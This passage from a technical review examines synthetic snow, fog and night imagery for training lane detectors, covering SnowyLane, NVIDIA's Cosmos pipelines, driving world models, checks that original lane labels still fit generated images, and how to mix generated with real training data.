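- **Medium:** vehicles have left tyre tracks, and snow covers part of the markings at the road's edge.
- **High:** snow hides all the markings and asphalt.

The medium level therefore includes the tracks that mislead detectors on real roads. Half the frames at each level also include delineators, the white posts that line German rural roads. *SnowyLane* uses these to calculate where the hidden markings are. The posts stand half a metre outside the markings, and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. An object detector finds the posts with a camera or lidar, and the software joins each one to the next with a Bézier curve:

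B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²t·P₁ + 3(1 − t)t²·P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the positions of the two posts, and t runs from 0 at the first to 1 at the second. P₁ and P₂ set the curve's direction at each end. Moving the curve half a metre towards the road gives the outer lane line. The distance between posts on opposite sides gives the number of lanes. If they are 8 metres apart, there are (8 − 1)/3.5 = 2 lanes.

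The table gives accuracy on fully covered roads with posts. For the three lane detectors, it is the share of points within 5 pixels of the label. For the post-based methods, it is measured in 3D, with a limit of 10 centimetres. For the last column, the researchers also added falling snow to the training and test data.

| Method | Trained on summer | Trained on snow | Trained on snow, with snowfall |
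|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN, lane lines | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| RESA, lane lines | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| UFLD, lane lines | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Faster R-CNN, posts by camera | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| YOLOv5, posts by camera | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| PV-RCNN, posts by lidar | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Training on snow greatly improved SCNN and RESA, but UFLD reached 0.62 without any snowy training frames, which shows that results from simulated roads can be misleading. *SnowyLane* attributes UFLD's score to the roads always having two lanes of the same width, so the detector could learn the layout in summer and predict it under snow. The other detectors may have benefited in the same way. They did not need the posts, since SCNN scored higher (0.85) on snow-covered roads without them.

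White posts were hard to detect against snow in camera images. Camera detectors trained on summer data found none of them. Training on snowy scenes helped, but most of that gain disappeared when snow was falling. Lidar detectors did not need training on snowy scenes. *SnowyLane* concludes that snowfall has no significant effect, which fits the lidar results but not the camera results.

*SnowyLane* also reports that the posts give much better 3D accuracy than the lane detectors, but that comparison is doubtful. After snow training, SCNN's image accuracy on lightly covered roads was 0.92, the same as in summer, but its 3D accuracy was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in summer. Lines that are correct in the image should be nearly correct on the road, so the conversion to 3D may be at fault. All the test frames were also simulated, so the results don't show how well any of these methods would work in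 real snow.

### How Cosmos-Drive-Dreams makes a clip

A video model can replace the simulator's renderer and still take its geometry from a map. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that NVIDIA built this way.

The pipeline first projects lane lines, road boundaries, crossings, signs and traffic lights from a 3D map into the camera's view for every frame, along with a box for each vehicle. The result is a video of coloured lines and boxes.

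Map errors matter less when generating video than when labelling real footage. With the focal length used above, a lane line that is 10 centimetres out of place in the map will miss the real paint by 10 pixels when projected at a distance of 10 metres. In generated video, the model draws a new road to fit the map, so there is no real paint to miss. The same applies to errors from the model that Ren and colleagues trained to estimate the map from ordinary dashcam video. Misalignment is harmful when real clips and their projected maps are used as training data. For their lane-detection experiments on the Waymo Open Dataset, Ren and colleagues removed clips whose maps fitted poorly.

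Next, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrites the clip's caption for seven conditions: morning, golden hour, night, sun, rain, snow and fog. Its instructions are to change only the weather or time of day, so that the caption still matches the map. In one example, the snowy version of a suburban street lined with palm trees still has the palms, with snow on their fronds. The captions describe fog only in words, so an engineer cannot set the visibility in metres, as is possible with Koschmieder's law.

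A diffusion model with a ControlNet then turns the map video and the new caption into a four-second, 121-frame clip at 1,280 by 704 pixels. Another model can extend the first 57 frames to the car's other cameras.

This video model learned much of its weather from real recordings. NVIDIA started with a general model trained on tens of millions of clips and trained it further on about 20,000 hours of driving, selected for their mix of weather, light and traffic. The ControlNet learned from another dataset, 750 hours of driving with annotated maps and vehicle boxes. The pipeline therefore generates more examples of the kinds of bad weather that NVIDIA's cars had already recorded, and it needs an existing map to produce labels without manual annotation.

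Finally, a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, checks each clip for vanishing objects, distorted shapes, glitches and sudden jumps. The pipeline discarded 3% of clips, whereas people checking InstructPix2Pix's fog images discarded 30%. The lower rate may reflect a better generator, but the filter is also lenient. Its instructions allow minor imperfections and do not mention lane lines. It also judges the video without the map, so it cannot detect a lane line that is in the wrong place if the line looks smooth and steady.

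Ren and colleagues found that their generated clips improved 3D lane detection, and they released 81,802 of them. They started with 5,843 real clips, cut each into two parts, and rendered each part in seven conditions. Since 5,843 × 2 × 7 is exactly 81,802, the release seems to contain a clip for every combination. Rejected clips may therefore still be in the set unless the pipeline replaced them, so it is worth filtering the set before training on it.

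### Whether the video follows the map

In *Transfer2.5 Multiview Generation with World Scenario Map Control with Cosmos Predict2.5 Multiview*, Cai and Ferroni note that NVIDIA's text-driven model makes plausible driving videos but gives no control over lane configurations. Adding a map provides that control, and a lane detector can test how well the map control works.

NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Transfer2.5* reports a test on 1,000 clips. The researchers ran a 3D lane detector called LATR on the generated videos and compared its output with the human-drawn labels. Cosmos-Drive-Dreams uses the Cosmos-Transfer1 model.

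| Video | Lane F1 | Sideways error far from the car | Line type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Transfer1 | 0.604 | 0.524 | 0.899 |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.637 | 0.487 | 0.904 |
| Real | 0.637 | 0.480 | 0.905 |

LATR detected the newer model's lanes as easily as real ones, which is good evidence that the lines are present and roughly in place. LATR is too imprecise to confirm more than that. Its sideways error on real video is nearly half a metre, assuming the figures are in metres, as is usual. By comparison, F1@75 allows a shift of 4.3 pixels, which is only 17 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The published scores also combine all clips, so they do not show whether the lines stay in place as well in generated snow as in sunshine.

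Cosmos-Transfer2.5 did less well in a test of camera movement. *HelloWorld* (September 2026), a paper on a rival model, estimated the camera's path from generated videos and compared it with the path the model was supposed to follow. The direction of view was off by 5.5 degrees for Cosmos-Transfer2.5 and 2.0 degrees for HelloWorld. Even a two-degree error shifts the whole image by about 35 pixels. Some of the measured error probably comes from the network that estimated the path, but the comparison includes no real video to show how much.

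*HelloWorld* also checked whether overlapping cameras showed the same scene. Matching points disagreed by 6.5 pixels for Cosmos-Transfer2.5, 4.2 for HelloWorld and 1.7 for real video. NVIDIA measured 2.3 pixels for its own model and 1.8 for real video on other clips. *HelloWorld* counts any pair of views with too few matches as an eight-pixel error, which may explain part of the difference. An independent test of both models on the same clips is needed to determine how well they preserve the geometry.

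### Driving world models in 2026

Researchers call these systems world models because they predict how the view will change as the car and the traffic move. Several companies now have one but mostly use it to test driving software.

Waymo (2026) built its World Model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can change the road layout, the car's route, the weather or the time of day, and the model produces both camera images and lidar data. Waymo's examples include snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and on a tropical street. The company argues that because Genie was trained on a very large and diverse set of videos, the model can show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The announcement contains no measurements, including of how accurately the lane lines follow the requested layout. Waymo also still collects data in real snow, and its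 *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) mentions tens of thousands of miles in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula, as well as tests on closed courses.

The British company Wayve has taken a similar approach. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) reports that Wayve's first model, GAIA-1, generated driving scenes from video, text and actions, and that GAIA-2 added multiple cameras and finer control. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reported the third version in December 2025. According to EVMagz, GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, trained on about ten times as much data as GAIA-2, and is meant partly to test how driving systems cope when visual conditions change.

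Results from training models on generated images are more relevant to lane detection. *FrozenDrive* (2026) generated rain and night versions of ordinary scenes from the nuScenes dataset and used them to train SparseDrive, a network that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. At night, SparseDrive detected objects and mapped the road better when trained on these images than on images from hand-made filters or two other generators. Mapping includes finding lane dividers, so this result is relevant to lane detection but does not measure it directly. In *Drive&Gen* (2025), adding generated video to real training data reduced a planner's average position error over five seconds from 0.7548 to 0.7333, and it also helped on real rainy drives.

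Gains attributed to generated images can come from extra training instead. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier researchers often trained first on synthetic data and then on real data, which doubled the total number of training passes. When the comparison network was trained on only real data for twice as many passes, the advantage of the synthetic data almost disappeared.

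### Compared with editing a photograph

An edited photograph can keep the worn paint, patched asphalt and odd junctions of a real street. But a map usually records where a line runs and not how faded it is, so the video model has to generate the wear without that information and may make every line look too clean.

Software can use a map to generate roads and viewpoints that no camera recorded, which editing existing photographs cannot do. In a tool from Ren and colleagues, the user places a virtual camera at a few points along a road and the software fills in the drive between them. Zhao and colleagues note that preserving the annotations in HG-Lane may introduce "some location bias", and five weather versions of one photograph all have the same lane positions. Using seven captions to generate scenes from one recorded drive also repeats lane positions unless the user changes the route.

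Video models keep a puddle or a patch of snow in place from one frame to the next, whereas editing frames separately can make it flicker. This consistency matters for testing a whole driving system, or for a detector that uses several frames, but most detectors trained on CULane process one image at a time and gain little from it. Consistency also weakens as clips get longer. On driving clips, the error in *HelloWorld*'s camera position grew from 0.68 metres over 29 frames to 5.59 metres over 100.

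Generating video takes far more time and computing power than editing single images. HG-Lane ran on a single graphics card, whereas Ren and colleagues say their method needs a lot of both. Many frames in a generated video are also nearly the same. At 45 mph, a four-second clip covers about 80 metres of road, so its 121 frames offer much less variety than 121 separate photographs. The computing needed is falling, however, and *HelloWorld* cut its denoising steps from 20 to four. NVIDIA's latest model, *Cosmos 3* (2026), comes in two sizes. NVIDIA recommends a workstation card for the 16-billion-parameter version and data-centre hardware for the 64-billion-parameter one.

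Whether someone can use these models depends on what the company releases and what data the user has. NVIDIA publishes the weights and training code for Cosmos 3 and allows commercial use of Cosmos-Transfer2.5. The driving version of Cosmos-Transfer2.5 requires seven map videos, one for each camera. CULane users cannot supply these videos because the dataset has images from only one camera and lane labels in pixels, without a 3D map.

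They could use the general version, which extracts edges from ordinary video automatically. *Autonomous Vehicle Domain Adaptation Gallery*, by Wagwani, Matveiev and colleagues, shows it changing the weather and light in both real and simulated drives. A simulator provides exact lane labels with its video, and the video model only has to make the scene look real. But in NVIDIA's tests, the edges in the output matched those in the input with an F1 of only 0.49, so the lane labels would need as much checking as those of an edited photograph.

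## Checking that the original lane labels still fit

Lane labels can be reused only if each lane line is where it was in the original photograph, no line has appeared or vanished, and the labels still describe what the detector should output for the new image. Fog added by formula cannot move or add a line, but it can hide one. A GAN or a diffusion model can violate all three conditions, sometimes in an image that looks good.

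### Moved, altered and invented lines

If a generator moves a lane line 10 pixels sideways, which is exactly the limit at F1@50, a detector that followed the visible paint perfectly would just fail to match the label. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the shift is 40 centimetres on the road at a distance of 40 metres. Shifts in random directions mostly make a detector less precise, but a consistent shift is worse. If the generator widens every snowy road, the detector learns to place lines inside the paint, and a test on images from the same generator counts those misplaced lines as correct.

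Real photographs provide some evidence that small shifts between label and image matter. *Label Correction for Road Segmentation Using Road-side Cameras* (Toikka, Alamikkotervo and Ojala, 2025) used pictures from 927 fixed cameras across Finland, collected over one winter. The researchers marked the road by hand in one frame per camera and reused that label for the camera's other frames. Wind, vibration and temperature changes turn such cameras slightly, so software estimated each movement and shifted the label to match. A network trained only on the hand-labelled frames had an IoU of 87.83 on dashcam images of snowy roads. Reusing the labels raised this to 90.56, and correcting their position raised it to 94.72.

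The correction step also discarded about two thirds of the frames because it could not align them, so some of the gain may come from dropping bad images. Two other networks, built on a large pretrained model, changed by less than a point. But these labels covered the whole road, and a thin lane line loses far more of its overlap from the same shift.

Turning a dashed line into a solid one makes a label wrong if the label includes the line type. *LineNet* (2018), for example, sorts markings into six types, including white solid and white dashed. A detector trained on images altered this way could report a solid line where the driver is allowed to cross. CULane labels stay correct because they record only position and continue through the gaps between dashes.

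The image generator may add a bright streak to wet asphalt that the original label doesn't mark. If the streak looks like a lamp's reflection, the label is still correct and the detector learns to ignore reflections, but if it looks exactly like lane paint, the label is wrong and the detector learns to ignore paint. A reasonable test is whether a person who sees only the generated image would mark the streak as a lane line.

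The same test applies to tyre tracks, and images with recognisable tracks are worth keeping. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expanded the *LanEvil* benchmark, which includes skid marks, repaired strips of road and reflections from white and yellow street lamps. They also took images on which a detector had done badly, cut out patches where its attention did not match the real lanes, and blended them into ordinary training images. This improved performance under such illusions by 4.23%.

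In deep snow, drivers follow one another's tracks, which may run between the painted lanes. A car that followed the lane markings hidden under the snow could then be out of line with the traffic around it. Snow also builds up along the edges and narrows the road, and Toikka and colleagues acknowledge that their reused labels still mark the full width. In both cases, the label is in the right place but may no longer show where a car should drive.

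### Markings buried under snow

When snow covers the paint completely, keeping the original label trains the detector to draw a line it cannot see.

The argument for doing so is that people can do it, as CULane's annotators did, and a network may be able to learn the same cues, such as kerbs, poles, parked cars and moving traffic. For *Ithaca365*, Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022) drove the same 15-kilometre route 40 times in different weather. They marked the road on a 3D map built from drives in good weather and projected the result into images from other days, including snowy ones. The table shows how well the better of their two networks found the road in snowy images, measured by IoU. Each version was trained on the same number of images.

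| Training images | Road within 30 metres | Road beyond 30 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 88.7 | 47.0 |
| Night | 92.0 | 52.4 |
| Snowy | 92.9 | 54.6 |

A network trained and tested on sunny images scored 95.5 and 57.3, both less than three points above the snow-trained network's scores on snow. Snowy images therefore seem to contain most of the information needed to find the road. Training on night images helped almost as much, perhaps because it also made the network rely less on how clear asphalt looks, although the weaker network did not benefit at long range. However, finding the road is easier than finding the lines within it, because a kerb shows where the asphalt ends but not how many lanes it has.

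The argument against is that the detector may learn to guess. UFLD apparently did this in *SnowyLane*, where it was trained only on summer images and predicted the usual two-lane layout under snow. On fully covered roads, it still scored 0.94 out of 1 (completely safe) on a separate measure of how safely a car could drive using its output, so that score didn't reveal the guessing. On a road with a third lane, the same guess could put the car across a lane boundary.

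Confident guessing also removes the warning that lines can't be found. A driving system can return control to the driver when its detector finds no lines, but it will keep driving if the detector draws plausible lines on any white surface.

Three tests can help to show whether a detector infers lanes from the scene or guesses them from a memorised layout. Covering the kerbs and traffic in a test image should make the detector worse or less confident if it infers, but should barely change its output if it guesses. The detector should also clearly beat a baseline that draws the average lane position on every image. The third test is to run it on bends and on roads with different numbers of lanes, where a memorised layout is wrong.

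### Keeping, masking or marking hidden lines

Keeping the label is the simplest option and matches CULane's scoring of its test images, in which a detector loses recall if it misses a hidden line. It works best when snow hides only part of a line. *OpenSatMap* (2024), a dataset of satellite images, uses a stricter rule that could be adapted for generated snow. Its annotators label a partly hidden line only if they can infer its full shape with high confidence, and they leave fully hidden lines unlabelled.

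Masking leaves the hidden stretch of a lane line out of the training loss, so the detector's predictions there don't affect training. Deleting the label instead marks the hidden line as background, so training penalises the detector for inferring it correctly. However, masking doesn't train the detector to infer hidden lines.

The third option is to keep the position and mark it as hidden. *LineNet*'s annotators drew hidden stretches as dotted lines, but they drew the gaps between dashes the same way. *OMR* (2024), a detector for video, predicts a separate map of obstacles that cover the road. Lane datasets contain no such maps, so the training labels for this map come from another network that recognises cars, buses, riders and other objects. A version for snow would need a different source of labels. Planning software could then treat an inferred line more cautiously than a visible one,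 but CULane's scores would not reflect the distinction.

Whether to keep an original label can depend on whether annotators agree. For their illusion benchmark, Zhang and colleagues had two groups annotate each image independently and a third check the averaged result. Two annotators could likewise draw the lanes on a sample of generated snow images without seeing the originals. If their lines fall within about 10 pixels of each other and of the original label, the image contains enough evidence to keep the label. If they disagree, it is safer to mask the line or mark it as hidden.

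### Inspecting an overlay

Reviewers should start by drawing the original labels over a random sample of generated images. A shift of 4.3 pixels, the limit for F1@75, shrinks to less than three pixels when a CULane image is displayed 1,000 pixels wide. Reviewers therefore need to zoom in and switch between the original and the generated image, looking at the near, middle and far parts of each line.

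If reviewers find no errors in a sample of n images, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. For a sample of 300, that limit is about 1%. Each weather or lighting condition needs its own sample because a generator may handle them differently. HG-Lane, for example, runs a second stage on its night images but not on its snow images.

### Comparing road masks

Software can check every image for larger changes by comparing the shape of the road before and after editing. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, where they tested driving software in a simulator. They used diffusion models to change the season, place and weather in the simulator's images, but required the road to keep its shape.

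The check uses a measure called One Class – Targeted Semantic Segmentation (OC-TSS). A network marks each pixel of the original and generated images as road or background. OC-TSS then scores the similarity of the two road masks from 0 to 1, and the software rejects any generated image that scores below 0.9. The researchers chose this threshold after comparing 150 simulator images of straight roads, left turns and right turns, because they preferred to lose some valid images rather than accept invalid ones.

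| Method | Images accepted | Can the road surface change? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing by instruction with InstructPix2Pix | About 52% | Yes |
| Inpainting, then refinement with ControlNet | About 88% | Yes, guided by an edge map |
| Inpainting only | Over 99% | No |

Inpainting changes only the area outside the road, so its acceptance rate is high by design. It cannot make the asphalt look wet or put snow on the markings. The 88% figure is more relevant to HG-Lane, which also uses an edge-guided ControlNet.

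Baresi and colleagues then showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the software had accepted, and asked whether the road was the same in both images of each pair. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| Software's decision | People judged the road the same | People judged it different |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected | 16 | 20 |

The published false-positive figure of 3% is three wrongly accepted pairs out of all 87. Someone building a training set needs to know what share of the accepted images are wrong, which is three out of 51, or about 6%. With so few pairs, the true rate could be from about 1% to 16%. The software also accepted 13% of the pairs that people judged different and rejected 25% of those they judged the same. These figures all exclude the 21 pairs on which people disagreed, which may include the hardest cases.

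None of this measures whether lane lines stayed in place, because the participants judged only the road's shape and the direction of its turn. The mask has the same limitation. OC-TSS comes from *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024), whose "road" class for lane keeping includes the central and outer lane lines. If a centre line moves half a metre across the asphalt, becomes solid or disappears, every pixel involved still counts as road and the score stays at 1.

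Even a sideways shift of the whole road can pass the check. Suppose the road is 800 pixels wide on average and the score is the IoU of the two masks. A shift of d pixels gives an IoU of (800 − d) / (800 + d), which stays above 0.9 until d reaches 42 pixels, about ten times the shift F1@75 allows. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues used a looser limit of 80% when checking their projected road labels, which would permit a shift of 89 pixels on the same road.

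Lambertenghi and Stocco found that OC-TSS correlated only modestly with driving errors. On images from a 1:16-scale model car, its correlation with a network's steering error ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. A road mask is an easy way to find bent roads and invented junctions, but lane lines need a separate check.

### Running a trusted detector on both images

A lane detector can check whether the original labels still fit a generated image. *DriveDreamer4D* (2024) introduced NTL-IoU, which measures the overlap between the lanes a detector finds in a generated image and the true lanes projected into the same view. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), a system for editing driving scenes, used it to test whether a final diffusion step damaged the lanes. The score fell from 52.11 to 50.96 after that step.

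The original images must be tested too, because they scored only 52 before diffusion. Most of the shortfall from 100 therefore predates diffusion, and some of it probably comes from the detector. The drop of 1.15 points is a better estimate of the damage from diffusion. An average can't show whether many lines moved slightly or a few vanished, so checking the labels requires comparing individual lines.

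| Detector's result on the original | Result on the generated image | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | Matches the label | Keep the image |
| Matches the label | Line found, but displaced | Reject, or inspect if the shift is small |
| Matches the label | Line missing | Inspect: the line may be gone or only hard to see |
| Matches the label | Extra line found | Inspect: it may be invented paint or a realistic reflection |
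| Does not match the label | Any | Use another check |

The detector should already work well on real images of the target weather. It should not have trained on images from the generator under test, because it could have learned to correct for any shift that generator introduces in the lane markings and would then miss it.

Lines that a detector misses are the difficult case, because bad-weather images are generated to be hard for detectors. Rejecting every HG-Lane snow image in which a CLRNet trained on normal images missed a line would remove much of the snow and leave the easiest images. Toikka and colleagues had this problem with their alignment filter. Many of the frames it discarded showed low light or extreme weather, and they would have liked to keep those for training.

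### Rejecting and regenerating

When an image fails, the software can try again with a different random seed. These retries make an unreliable generator slower than its time per image suggests. In tests by Baresi and colleagues, InstructPix2Pix took 0.89 seconds per image and inpainting took 1.25. But 52% of InstructPix2Pix's images were accepted, so it needs about 1.9 attempts for each usable one. A complete test run took 77 minutes with InstructPix2Pix and 53 with inpainting.

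Repeated rejection can also leave the training set with fewer sharp bends and worn markings than the original photographs had, if those scenes fail most often. After a few failed attempts, it's better to annotate the generated image by hand or keep the unaltered photograph than to drop the scene. A record of rejections by road type and weather would show which scenes are being lost. It should also include what each filter checks, since a general quality filter, such as the one Ren and colleagues used on video clips, may not check lane positions.

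### Seed selection and location bias in HG-Lane

Zhao and colleagues suggest generating several versions with different seeds, scoring each with F1@50 and FID, and choosing the seed that best balances lane accuracy and realism. FID compares sets of images, so this works for choosing a seed for a whole batch but not for judging a single image.

The F1@50 part is biased towards easy images. Suppose one seed gives light snow and a score of 90, while another gives heavy snow and a score of 60. The lower score may mean that lines have moved, or only that the snow hides them as real snow would. Choosing the first seed makes the training set milder, and makes the benchmark easier too if the test images come from the same process. F1@50 also counts a line as correct when it has shifted by almost 10 pixels, so a high score does not guarantee accurate labels. A better rule would be to compare only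 versions with similar amounts of snow and choose the one whose visible lines have moved least.

HG-Lane also has a location bias, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and exact labels would not remove it. Their training and validation sets contain 24,000 images across six conditions. If each photograph appears once in each condition, as their matched examples suggest, there are only 4,000 different lane layouts. A detector can learn which lane positions are common and use them to guess when it cannot see the paint.

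Repeated layouts can also inflate test scores. CLRNet scored over four points higher on normal test images after training on all six conditions than after training on the same total number of normal images. The variety of weather may explain this, but so could having versions of one photograph in both the training and test sets, because the detector would already have trained on the test layouts. Zhao and colleagues report a 7:1:2 split but do not say whether they kept all versions of a photograph together. Their separate test on real bad-weather photographs avoids this problem. In a similar dataset, splitting by source photograph would prevent the overlap, and flipping or shifting training images together with their labels can reduce the location bias.

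## Mixing generated and real images in training

After generated images pass the label checks, the engineer has to decide how many to use, what weather they should show and how severe it should be. A reasonable starting point is one generated image for every two real ones, concentrated on the conditions where the detector is weakest. A fair comparison also has to account for longer training and simple pixel effects, which can produce much of the gain that researchers credit to generated images.

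### Pool size, share and training length

The "ratio of generated to real images" can refer to the images on disk or to the images drawn during training. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a study of object detection, sets the two separately. It generates ten images for each real one but draws half of all training examples from the real images, so each real image is used ten times as often as each generated one. With the share fixed at half, adding more generated images to the pool kept improving the detector. However, the study used only 32 to 512 real images, so the generated images could add a lot of variety.

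Ren and colleagues also separate the two, by using a random selection of their generated clips in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Their ratio R is the number of generated clips per real clip in an epoch. Generated clips therefore make up R/(1 + R) of the clips in an epoch, which is a third at R = 0.5, half at R = 1 and three quarters at R = 3.

Adding images also makes each epoch longer. Liu and colleagues added 13,000 night images to CULane's 88,880 training images and trained for 12 epochs, so the detector processed 156,000 more images than it would have without them. A detector trained only on the real images would need 13.8 epochs to process as many.

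*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* shows how much training length can matter. An object detector trained on 28,130 real samples had a mean average precision of 34.5, and doubling the number of epochs raised this to 38.4. Detectors trained for the doubled length with images from four earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1, all below the 38.4 from real data alone. *AutoAWG* (2026) reports that weather-edited driving video raised another detector's score from 35.53 to 37.52. This gain is smaller than the one from doubled training, so it is convincing only if both versions trained for equally long.

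### Night images added to CULane

Liu and colleagues tested their generated images on CULane's real test images, using the segmentation detector ERFNet. They varied the number of generated images per real low-light image. A ratio of 1 corresponds to the 13,000 images in their main experiment. Scores are F1@50 except in the crossroad column, which shows the number of false lanes.

| Generated per real low-light image | Night | Shadow | Normal | Dazzle light | Crossroad | Total |
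|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 71.3 | 91.5 | 66.0 | 2,199 | 73.1 |
| 0.25 | 68.7 | 70.1 | 91.8 | 65.6 | 2,385 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 91.9 | 64.4 | 2,739 | 73.7 |
| 1 | 69.4 | 76.2 | 91.8 | 66.4 | 2,346 | 73.9 |
| 2 | 69.7 | 71.6 | 91.7 | 64.8 | 2,622 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 75.3 | 91.5 | 65.3 | 2,738 | 73.8 |

The night score improved at every ratio of generated to real images, but raising the ratio from 0.5 to 4 added only 0.1 points. The smallest set, about 3,250 generated images, produced most of the gain.

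The rise in the shadow score from 71.3 to 76.2 is less reliable. It's hard to see why shadows would benefit from a ratio of 1 or 4 but barely from 2, so much of the variation is probably chance. Averaged over the five ratios, the gain is 1.6 points instead of 4.9. Liu and colleagues concluded that 1 was the best ratio, but they compared the ratios on the test images, which favours the luckiest run.

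False lanes at crossroads increased by 7% to 25% across the ratios tested, possibly because labels on lines that have almost disappeared in the dark train the detector to predict lanes from little visual evidence. An ordinary CycleGAN also increased false lanes, to 2,402. It raised the night score to 68.9, so most of the night gain did not depend on SIM-CycleGAN's changes.

Liu and colleagues also trained ERFNet on 13,000 generated low-light images and, separately, on 13,000 real ones. They compared the two on CULane's validation images after each epoch. The detector learned faster from the generated images but also overfitted sooner, fitting details of the training images that do not carry over to new ones. They attribute this to the noise and interference in real images, which the generated ones lack. This would also explain why quadrupling the number of generated images helped so little.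 They did not report lane F1 for this comparison, so it does not show how many generated night images are worth one real one.

### Generated video and pixel effects

Ren and colleagues compared their generated clips with Albumentations, a software library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by changing pixels directly, which takes much less computation than using a trained generator. They trained LATR, the 3D lane detector, on 2,000 real clips from RDS-HQ, NVIDIA's own recordings, and separately on 504 clips from the Waymo Open Dataset. To each set they added either pixel effects or generated clips, at R = 0.5 and R = 1. The table gives F1 on real test clips, using the better of the two ratios in each case. Because the lanes are in 3D, these scores cannot be compared with CULane's.

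| Test clips | Real clips only | With pixel effects | With generated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS-HQ, all | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.566 |
| RDS-HQ, rain | 0.458 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| RDS-HQ, fog | 0.524 | 0.551 | 0.573 |
| RDS-HQ, night | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.581 |
| Waymo, all | 0.428 | 0.446 | 0.451 |
| Waymo, extreme weather | 0.378 | 0.389 | 0.417 |
| Waymo, night | 0.402 | 0.412 | 0.455 |

Ren and colleagues report improvements of 10.4% in rain and 9.4% in fog. These are relative gains, and the absolute gains are just under five points each.

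On RDS-HQ, pixel effects gave about half the improvement that generated clips gave in every row. On Waymo's difficult clips, they gave only 28% of that improvement in extreme weather and 19% at night. The pixel effects used the same ratios as the generated clips, so they also serve as a rough control for longer training. The gain from generated clips over pixel effects is therefore better evidence that the generator helps than the gain over real clips alone.

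The two ratios performed about equally well. On Waymo, R = 1 was better at night (0.455 against 0.431) but worse in extreme weather (0.404 against 0.417). With only 144 validation clips in total, differences this small may be due to chance.

Generated clips help less as the detector trains on more real clips. At R = 0.5, they improved the fog score by 9.4% with 2,000 real clips but only 2.4% with 20,000. Ren and colleagues call this saturation and expect more clips and more varied captions to help. Another possible explanation is that the generator had trained on 750 hours of RDS-HQ. Its clips can pass on some of what it learned there, but a detector trained on 20,000 real clips has already learned more of this directly than one trained on 2,000.

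### Adding images or replacing them

In *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024) tested how the mix of real and generated images affects car detection, keeping the training set at about 1,540 images so that only the mix changed. They replaced clear-weather photographs, 20% at a time, with bad-weather images from the generator Midjourney. People had marked the cars in the generated images by hand. Accuracy in real fog and snow rose until generated images made up 80% of the set, then fell sharply when no real photographs remained. Accuracy in clear weather declined as the generated share grew.

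Researchers rarely have a practical reason to discard labelled photographs. Liu and colleagues kept all of theirs, and the score on normal images never fell below its starting point. Keeping the total number of training images fixed is mainly useful as a control, which is why Zhao and colleagues included a training set of normal images as large as their mixed one.

The best mix can also depend on the detector. Lian, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Data Augmentation Strategies for Robust Lane Marking Detection*, altered 2,200 CULane images to look as though they were taken by a camera on the car's door. After training on the altered images alone, SCNN reached an F1 of 0.69 on real door-camera images. When cropped originals were mixed in, its F1 was only 0.28 because it missed 84% of the lines. Another detector, UFLDv2, did best with the mixture, reaching an F1 of 0.65, while training it on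 the altered images alone failed because there were too few. A ratio tuned for one detector may therefore not suit another, although the test images came from a single seven-minute video and a change of viewpoint is a bigger shift than a change of weather.

### Which conditions and how severe

Choosing images to address a model's weaknesses can work better than adding images at random. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted driving scenes into 64 groups, measured how well a path-planning model did in each, and added generated scenes resembling its failures. They then retrained the model and repeated the process for five rounds.

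One planner trained on 85,000 real scenes scored 27.5 on a difficult benchmark. Adding 50,000 generated scenes chosen evenly raised the score to 29.5, while adding 50,000 chosen based on the planner's failures raised it to 32.4, close to the 32.6 achieved with 237,000 unselected scenes. On an ordinary benchmark, selection reduced the number of images needed but did not produce a higher score. For lane detection, scenes could be grouped by road type and driving conditions, such as bends at night or multi-lane roads in rain.

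Shapiro and colleagues found that training on fog does not always improve performance in fog. They added real photographs of one condition at a time to an object detector's clear-weather training set. On fog images, the detector scored 44.60 after training with fog photographs, 51.06 with rain and 51.35 with snow. On night images, however, it scored highest with night photographs, at 24.50, and no higher than 21.78 with any other single condition.

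Their generated night images did not have this effect. Training on them gave a score of 21.34 on real night photographs, slightly below the 21.79 from generated rain. Combining all the real conditions gave a higher overall score than any single one, but combining generated fog, rain and night gave 32.58, below the 33.25 from generated night alone. Each generated condition is therefore worth testing separately before it is combined with others.

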